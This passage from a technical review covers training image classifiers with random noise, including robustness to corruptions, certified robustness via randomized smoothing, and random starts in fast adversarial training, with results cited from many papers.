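At the most severe contrast level, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Noise training lowered it by 66 points, to about twice the 10% expected from guessing.

The average benefit for blur also does not hold for every type of blur. Of the five blurs in this test, noise training helped only with glass blur. Adversarial training helped with glass, zoom and Gaussian blur, and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two. In Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, however, noise training improved accuracy on every blur tested.

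The fog and contrast losses on ImageNet depend partly on how the test images are stored. The public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, noise training lowered Inception v3's accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. On the compressed files, both losses were only 0.1 points. Compression also hid most of the gain on noise. For the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly when the noise was applied in memory, but only 10% when the images came from the compressed files. Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files, so their small loss on fog may understate the problem.

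Adversarial training does more harm on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. Part of that gap reflects its accuracy on clean images, which was about 15 points lower. But accuracy on fog fell from 45.8% to 5.8%, which a general loss of accuracy can't explain.

### The frequency explanation

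Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and form fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Many blurs also mainly affect fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

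Noise training should therefore teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which then makes it vulnerable when the broad patterns change. For a linear model with squared error, where Gaussian noise training amounts to ridge regression, the effect has a simple formula. If the strengths of the waves are uncorrelated across images, noise training multiplies the weight on each wave by

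v/(v + σ²)

where v is the variance of that wave's strength. With σ = 0.1, a wave with v = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with v = 0.001 keeps only 9%.

To test the idea on real networks, Yin and colleagues added one wave of ℓ2 length 4 at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. A second test used noise of length 8 that contained only a narrow band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

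Putting a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network also improved accuracy on noise and blur and reduced it on fog and contrast, as noise training did. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filter changes the frequencies directly.

The explanation doesn't always predict what training will do. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it made the network more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on actual fog. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, possibly because fog also reduces contrast. A network trained on noise may learn to ignore faint differences, which are all that remain in a washed-out image.

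More varied training images can make up for some of the losses. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mix of image transformations chosen to raise accuracy on clean images, and found that it improved accuracy on nearly every corruption. Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with stylised images, which are photographs redrawn with different textures. Adding the stylised images raised accuracy from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on contrast, but lowered it from 42% to 36% on zoom blur.

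### How many images need noise?

Training on a small share of noisy images may be enough to make a network robust to that same noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images corrupted, running each setting ten times.

A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when 20% of their pixels had salt-and-pepper noise. Corrupting 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and adding more noisy images helped little. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92%. The gains from Gaussian noise and blur also levelled off once about 10% of the training images, or about 4,500, were corrupted.

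Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained on, at the same strength. They conclude that a little noise improves resilience under real-world conditions, but their results show how quickly a network adapts to a known corruption. Carry-over to other corruptions could require a different share of noisy images.

### Noise with heavier tails

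The shape of the training noise affects carry-over to other corruptions more than the theory of small noise suggests. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, replaced Gaussian noise with noise from the alpha-stable distributions, a family with a parameter α between 0 and 2. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. Smaller values of α give heavier tails, so very large changes are more common, and the variance is infinite when α is below 2.

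Clipped Cauchy noise resembles a mixture of mild additive noise and salt-and-pepper noise. At a scale of 0.1, half of the draws are smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, but about 13% are large enough to turn a mid-grey value fully black or white. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, this happens to fewer than one value in a million.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using ten noisy copies and one clean copy of each image. In a further variant, "multiple noise", the copies came from six values of α. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C:

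| Training | All corruptions | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 60.5% | 49.1% | 66.9% | 33.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.3% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 58.3% |
| Cauchy noise | 68.9% | 75.6% | 69.4% | 66.6% |
| Multiple noise | 68.5% | 74.2% | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The advantage on impulse noise is unsurprising, since Cauchy training includes similar damage. The gains on blur are more interesting because the training images contained no blur. Yuan and colleagues did not list separate results for fog or contrast, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on heavy-tailed noise avoids the usual losses on those corruptions.

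These networks were also weak by the standards of the time. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 76.3% on the same benchmark without noise training, so the advantage of Cauchy noise might shrink in a better network. On corrupted MNIST digits, a tiny network gained less than one point from Cauchy noise compared with Gaussian noise, but almost six from multiple noise.

Training on heavy-tailed noise also helped with data other than images. Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings of heartbeats and of hand movements in Brazilian sign language, then added noise with different values of α to the test recordings. Averaged over these noises, relative accuracy was 7.6% higher for heartbeats and 15.7% higher for hand movements after training on Cauchy noise than after training on Gaussian noise. However, the test sets contained only 100 and 90 recordings, and most of the test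 noises were heavy-tailed, which favoured the networks trained on such noise.

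## What can be guaranteed when the noise is also applied at prediction time?

A classifier trained on noise may still make errors very close to clean images, and testing cannot rule them out. Randomized smoothing provides a proof, but only for a smoothed classifier built from the original network, which is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds noise at prediction time as well. It runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain size, the certified radius, can change it. Gaussian noise gives a radius in ℓ2, uniform noise in ℓ1 and random zeroing in ℓ0.

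### The procedure

Most later work follows the procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. To classify a new image, draw a small number of noisy copies with the same σ, such as 100. The class that the base classifier returns most often is the candidate, A.
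3. Draw a much larger set of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA, the probability that the base classifier assigns a random noisy copy to A. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
5. If the bound is above ½, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set must be new because A may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the estimate.

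A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is only useful if pA is high, which is why noise training is needed. With σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of 13.9 from the original. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify such copies. Clipping the noisy values doesn't affect the proof, because the clipping step counts as part of the base classifier.

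### Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 radius

For Gaussian noise, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. It can change the answer only if it reduces A's share of the votes to one half or less. Since the region that the base classifier labels A can have any shape, the guarantee must hold for the worst case, which is the region that contains a share pA of the copies around x and the smallest possible share of the copies around x + δ.

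By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst region consists of the points that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the second. For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, this ratio depends only on the position along δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that direction the noise is a single normal draw, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the shift, A keeps at least a share of

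Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce A's share to 87% at worst.

This formula is the same as the one in Ford and colleagues' half-space model, with an error rate of 1 − pA. In that model it gave only an estimate, which relied on the boundary being flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee for a boundary of any shape.

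Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be enlarged if pA is all that is known about a two-class base classifier. Any longer perturbation changes the smoothed prediction of some base classifier with the same pA. Two earlier proofs for Gaussian noise gave smaller radii for the same votes.

With more than two classes, the formula treats all votes against A as votes for a single rival. If the strongest rival has probability pB, a more general version gives

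R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose A has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%. The simple rule abstains because A has no majority, while the general formula gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues used the simple rule in practice because it needs a reliable bound on only one probability.

### The cost of sampling

The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii:

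| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies extends the radius by less than the previous one. Raising σ extends the radius in direct proportion, but also makes the copies harder to classify.

More copies also increase the radius when the votes are split. At σ = 0.25, if 99 of 100 copies are labelled A, the lower bound on pA is 0.911 and the radius is 0.34. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies are labelled A, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 0.57.

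In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies on a single graphics card took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about two months, so they certified 500.

Making a prediction without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and accuracy was 65% at σ = 0.25. The classifier abstained on 12% of images because the leading class wasn't far enough ahead, but on only 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker's perturbation just inside the certified radius can't make A lose the full vote, but it can reduce A's share to barely above one half, so that a classifier using a limited number of copies often abstains.

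### Uniform noise and the ℓ1 radius

With uniform noise between −λ and λ on each value, the noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation δ shifts the cube. Changing value i by δᵢ puts at most a fraction |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the original cube outside the shifted one. Summed over all values, the fraction outside is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

In the overlap, the copies of both images are equally likely and get the same labels. In the worst case, all the copies that drop out had voted for A and all the new ones vote for something else. A's share then falls by ‖δ‖₁/2λ, so A keeps its majority for every perturbation with an ℓ1 size below

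R = 2λ(pA − ½)

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derived this radius as a warm-up example. With λ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, it is 0.49, or about 125 brightness steps in total, which the attacker can distribute over the image in any way. The radius cannot exceed λ, even with a unanimous vote, because a shift of 2λ in one value separates the two cubes completely. Lee and colleagues considered the radius inadequate for this reason and ran no experiments with it.

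The limit turned out to matter less than they expected, because λ can be much larger than the range of pixel values. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, tested many noise distributions and got the best certified accuracy in ℓ1 with uniform noise:

| ℓ1 radius | CIFAR-10, Laplace noise | CIFAR-10, uniform noise | ImageNet, Laplace noise | ImageNet, uniform noise |
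|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 47% | 26% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 28% | 14% | 39% |

Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was previously the best choice for ℓ1. The comparison somewhat favours uniform noise, because the networks trained with it also had stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for an image and its noisy copy. Without stability training, uniform noise still reached 18% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet at a radius of 4.

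Yang and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the noise. For images that the smoothed classifier only just gets right, the best noise shape is the one that loses the least volume when the attacker shifts it. This shape is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a ball for ℓ2 attacks. These shapes are known as Wulff crystals, and in physics they minimise a crystal's surface energy.

A Gaussian certificate also covers ℓ1 attacks of the same radius, since a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never greater than its ℓ1 norm. At equal variance and equal pA, uniform noise gives the larger ℓ1 radius when pA is below about 0.93, and Gaussian noise gives the larger one above that. For example, at pA = 0.99, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.289 gives a radius of 0.67, while uniform noise of the same variance (λ = 0.5) gives 0.49.

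### Removing the randomness

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, found a way to get the same ℓ1 radius without sampling. Instead of adding noise to a pixel value, they draw a threshold evenly from 0 to 2λ. If the threshold is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the value becomes the midpoint of whichever part it was in. If the threshold is above 1, the value becomes ½ and carries no information. (With λ below 0.5, several thresholds divide the range.)

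A clean value and an attacked value give different results only if the threshold falls between them, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. Adding these probabilities across pixels gives the same bound as before, which holds even if the thresholds for different pixels depend on each other. One random number can therefore set all the thresholds, each with its own fixed offset. Since stored images have only 256 brightness levels, that number has a limited number of distinct values, so the classifier can try them all and compute the vote exactly, without sampling error.

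Ordinary uniform noise doesn't allow this shortcut, because adding the same random amount to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels, where the base classifier checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The image (0.8, 0.2) always passes this test and (0.6, 0.4) always fails it, whatever amount is added to both pixels. The ℓ1 distance between the images is only 0.4, so the vote changes from 100% to 0% although the bound would limit the change to 40 percentage points.

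On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method raised certified accuracy from 27% to 36% at an ℓ1 radius of 4, but by only about one percentage point at a radius of 0.5. At the highest noise level (σ = 3.5, or λ ≈ 6.1), it needed about 3,100 copies per image instead of 100,000, and certification took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44.

With λ ≈ 6.1, about 92% of the thresholds are above 1, so most of the image is effectively erased. Ordinary uniform noise removes the information from the same share of values, but the network then has to learn to ignore a wide range of meaningless values instead of a single one. Levine and Feizi attribute much of their gain at high noise levels to this difference. At these levels, smoothing for ℓ1 is close to random zeroing.

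### Random ablation and the ℓ0 guarantee

The certificate for random zeroing has the simplest proof. In the ablation method that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d and removes the rest. Suppose an attacker has changed m pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean image and gets the same label. The probability that a copy keeps at least one attacked pixel is

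Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k)/C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. A's share of the votes can fall by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if pA − Δ is greater than one half.

For an MNIST digit with d = 784, k = 45 and m = 8, a copy contains none of the attacked pixels with a probability of 62%, so Δ = 0.38 and pA must exceed 0.88. If each pixel is instead zeroed independently with probability p, this probability is pᵐ, which is almost the same at the same removal rate. The guarantee holds however much the attacker changes the eight pixels.

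The choice of k involves a trade-off. Keeping fewer pixels makes it less likely that an attacked one survives, but it also gives the base classifier less to work with. Levine and Feizi reported these results, where the last column is the number of attacked pixels that at least half of the test images provably withstand:

| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
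| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Without ablation, the same kind of network reaches about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. Overfitting accounts for some of the drop in accuracy. With 75 pixels kept, the CIFAR-10 base classifier labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images, even though it almost never saw the same selection of pixels twice.

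The median digit withstood 31 changed pixels in an actual attack, almost four times the certified number. With k = 45, the proof can't certify more than 11 pixels even if the vote is unanimous, because it assumes that the attacker flips the vote on every copy that contains an attacked pixel, which a real attack rarely does.

For colour images, Levine and Feizi extended their two-number encoding of grey values to six numbers per pixel: red, green, blue and 1 minus each of these. A removed pixel is zero in all six, which is impossible for a real colour. On MNIST, replacing removed pixels with the average grey worked nearly as well, with 96.3% accuracy and a median guarantee of 7 pixels. That exact grey is rare in these images, so the network can still recognise most removed pixels.

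Lee and colleagues instead kept each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaced it with a random other value, so the noisy copy doesn't show which values are original. The median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST, compared with 8 for ablation. On ImageNet it was a single colour value, compared with 16 whole pixels. Levine and Feizi calculated that, at a similar share of retained values, an ablated ImageNet copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a randomly replaced one.

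### Patches and poisoned training data

An attacker limited to one patch of the image has fewer options than one who can choose pixels anywhere. Levine and Feizi later used this restriction to build a deterministic defence in which any one patch can affect only a limited share of the votes. Suppose each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps one vertical band four pixels wide, and the defence uses all 32 positions, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands. If 25 of the 32 copies vote for class A, at least 17 still do after the attack. Random ablation gives a much weaker guarantee here, because a five-by-five patch counts as 25 separate changes.

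The same reasoning applies to attacks on the training data. If each base classifier learns from only a small part of the data, a few inserted or deleted examples can influence only a few votes. Levine and Feizi published a defence of this kind in 2021. In both cases the number of votes is finite, so the classifier can count every vote instead of sampling.

### Certified accuracy in practice

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved these results in 2019 with the best noise level for each radius:

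| Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy, by ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| σ = 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) improved on these figures, reaching 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it.

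More recent work has also combined several base classifiers. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained five networks on noisy images, using the class probabilities from another network as labels, and smoothed their combined prediction. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best noise level and variant at each ℓ2 radius:

| ℓ2 radius | One network (2019 method) | Earlier ensemble (2020) | CEAR |
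|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 61% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 46% | 51% |
| 1.00 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.75 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, CEAR reached a certified accuracy of 17% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 9% for a single network. The gains are consistent, but picking the best of four CEAR variants at each radius favours the method. Sadig and colleagues also compared it only with methods from 2019 and 2020, so their results don't show how it ranks among current defences.

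### Limits in high dimension

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers ℓ∞ attacks, but only up to R/√d for an input with d values, because changing every value by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√d. Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, at which CEAR's certified accuracy was about 10%. An ImageNet input with 150,528 values requires a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying that radius would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in the ImageNet results covers a change of only about a third of one brightness step per value.

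Uniform noise guarantees a far smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise. By Lee and colleagues' formula, λ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99 give a radius of 0.0002 on CIFAR-10, about a twentieth of a brightness step. Gaussian noise with the same variance and the same pA gives 0.012, about three steps. When every value shifts slightly, the cubes of possible noisy inputs around the original and shifted images quickly lose overlap, so the radius falls like 1/d instead of 1/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also derives stricter upper limits for uniform noise.

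No other noise distribution can do much better than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks, according to a theorem by Yang and colleagues. It covers every method that uses only the class probabilities under noise. If the smoothed classifier must be able to distinguish any two images at an ℓp distance of 1, the radius at a given level of confidence is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and

d^(1/p − 1/2)

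The limit doesn't depend on the dimension d for p = 1 and p = 2, but it shrinks like 1/√d for p = ∞. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) finds that the amount of noise a certificate requires changes in a similar way at p = 2.

The condition set by Yang and colleagues is demanding for ℓ∞, though they describe it as very mild. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Few classification tasks require a network to distinguish such images, and the noise can be stronger when the task doesn't require it.

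Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. If a photograph is enlarged from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, averaging each four-by-four block of pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. The network can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which gives four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking. This works only if the class doesn't depend on the finer detail that a real high-resolution photograph contains.

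### Can random samples support a guarantee?

If random sampling rarely finds nearby errors, as Sutton and colleagues argue, how can 100,000 random copies prove that no small perturbation succeeds?

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so it only requires estimating a share of votes, not finding the base classifier's errors. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of noisy copies sampled, not on the input dimension. Errors too rare to appear in the sample have little effect on the vote.

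As an extreme example, suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 is wrong at every point within a distance of 1 of a clean image and right everywhere else. With σ = 0.25, the noisy copies are about 13.9 from the clean image, so in practice the base classifier labels them all correctly. The smoothed classifier is therefore right, with a certified radius of 0.95, even though the base classifier is wrong on the clean image and on every perturbed image within that radius.

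Sutton and colleagues are therefore right about the base classifier. The certificate applies only if the system uses the vote for its predictions, so someone who computes a certificate and then runs the base classifier on single images to save time has no guarantee.

### Noise at prediction time without a certificate

Many defences add noise at prediction time but don't take a large vote or compute a bound, and randomness by itself gives weak protection. Suppose a classifier uses one noisy copy per prediction and is right 95% of the time on a clean image. If an attack reduces this to 60%, each attempt has a 40% chance of success, and an attacker who can submit the same image five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote over many copies would still return the correct class.

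Noise also makes the gradient random, which can mislead an attack that uses only one draw of the noise. An adaptive attack removes most of this randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, and can then target the average prediction.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Perturbation-based Defenses* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared many such defences and found almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network had been trained with the perturbations. Attacks also transferred between defences, so the attacker didn't need to know which kind of perturbation a defence used. Adding noise only at prediction time is therefore a poor defence, and the benefit of noise at prediction time is hard to separate from the benefit of training with it.

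CEAR also adds noise at prediction time to hide its gradients. Its empirical results are much weaker evidence of robustness than its ℓ2 certificates, which don't depend on the choice of attack. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR, compared with 97% against a single smoothed network. But Sadig and colleagues attacked the single network directly, whereas they crafted each attack on CEAR against one member of the ensemble and then measured its success across all the members. An adaptive attacker would target the combined prediction, averaged over the noise.

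Some guarantees are possible without a vote. *On the Robustness of Randomized Classifiers to Adversarial Examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much accuracy an attack can remove on average from a classifier that gives a random answer. Stronger noise reduces the possible loss under attack, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images, as it does in randomized smoothing.

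## What does random noise add to adversarial training?

Adversarial training protects against crafted attacks far better than noise training does, but computing the perturbations takes most of the training time. Using a single gradient step takes much less computation, but training then tends to collapse. Random noise can prevent or at least delay this collapse.

### Why one gradient step is cheap, and how it fails

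Training with PGD needs one gradient computation for each attack step and one more to update the weights, so seven-step PGD needs eight per batch of images, while FGSM needs two. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found almost the same ratio in training time. One epoch, or pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

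The saving comes with a risk that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives an example from an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one epoch. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about what such a network scores on clean images.

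FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point per image, the corner of the ε-box that the gradient indicates. It is meant to do this by flattening the loss over the whole box, but it can instead bend the loss surface so that this corner becomes harmless while other points in the box stay harmful. This is unintended gradient masking, because the gradient at the clean image leads FGSM to the harmless corner while PGD finds the harmful points.

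Andriushchenko and Flammarion used random noise to measure how much the loss bends. They computed the gradient at the clean image and at a copy with uniform noise of limit ε, then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

The failure occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies even faint uniform noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible.

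### Starting from a random point

The remedy that Wong and colleagues proposed adds a random draw before the gradient step. For each training image x:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ, with each value uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and move every value of δ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip every value of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ with the correct label.

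Random starts were not new. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a more restricted kind in 2017, but their networks didn't withstand PGD. Wong and colleagues got these results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts as the test:

| Training | Step size α | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
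| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

A step of 16/255 is twice ε, so it moves every value to or past the edge of the allowed range, wherever the value started. After clipping, every change is exactly +ε or −ε, as in plain FGSM, and training collapses again.

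Wong and colleagues' method matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training in 2017, and they concluded that it is as effective as PGD training. However, PGD training with the same modern speed-ups was 4.6 points better. Wong and colleagues also confirmed the protection for small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which doesn't depend on any attack. They proved that 96.8% of digits withstand every perturbation up to ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

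### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM fails because its perturbations lack variety. FGSM changes every value by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every change to +ε or −ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't necessary.

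They argued instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Some values start on the far side of zero and don't reach the edge of the box. The typical ℓ2 length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89 times the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. With α = 2ε, the setting in which the random start failed, the lengths are equal. A shorter step stays closer to the clean image, where a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. If this explanation is right, shortening the FGSM step without adding randomness should work just as well. With a step of 7/255 and no randomness, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Both runs stopped early if a collapse began.

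The random start also works only within a narrow range of ε. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. Longer training can also trigger the collapse. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start postponed it from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun. In a test of this idea, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network overfitted and recovered several times and remained robust, while training with a random start alone failed after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovery is enough to keep FGSM training from failing, but it doesn't show that a random start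 works by helping the network recover.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds the cosine to the training objective to penalise the network when the gradients at the clean and noisy images point in different directions. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM.

### Stronger noise without clipping

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that more noise works better than less. They treated the noise as a change to the training image, not as part of the attack, so it no longer had to fit inside the ε-box. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

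x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with ηᵢ ~ U(−k, k)

By default, α = ε and k = 2ε, and no later step moves the result back towards x, so a single value can change by as much as 3ε.

Leaving out the clipping matters because clipping undoes part of the attack. Suppose the noise can change each value by up to 2ε, and clipping limits the total change to ε. If the noise has already pushed a value to that limit, a gradient step in the same direction has no effect. On average, clipping cancels half of the gradient step, so the network trains on something closer to plain noise.

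The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, again against PGD with 50 steps and ten starts. The PGD row comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who used the same architecture and also trained for 30 epochs. Its compute figure includes ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights.

| Training | Cost relative to FGSM | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
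|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 81.9% | 48.1% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| PGD, ten steps | 5.5 | 81.9% | 50.0% |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign's accuracy under attack with a third of the computation and comes within about two points of PGD training. It is two points more accurate under attack than the ordinary random start, but three and a half points less accurate on clean images. PGD training's lead grows with ε. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 33.2% for PGD training and 28.9% for GradAlign. Under AutoAttack at the same ε, de Jorge and colleagues measured 19.0% for N-FGSM and 18.4% for GradAlign.

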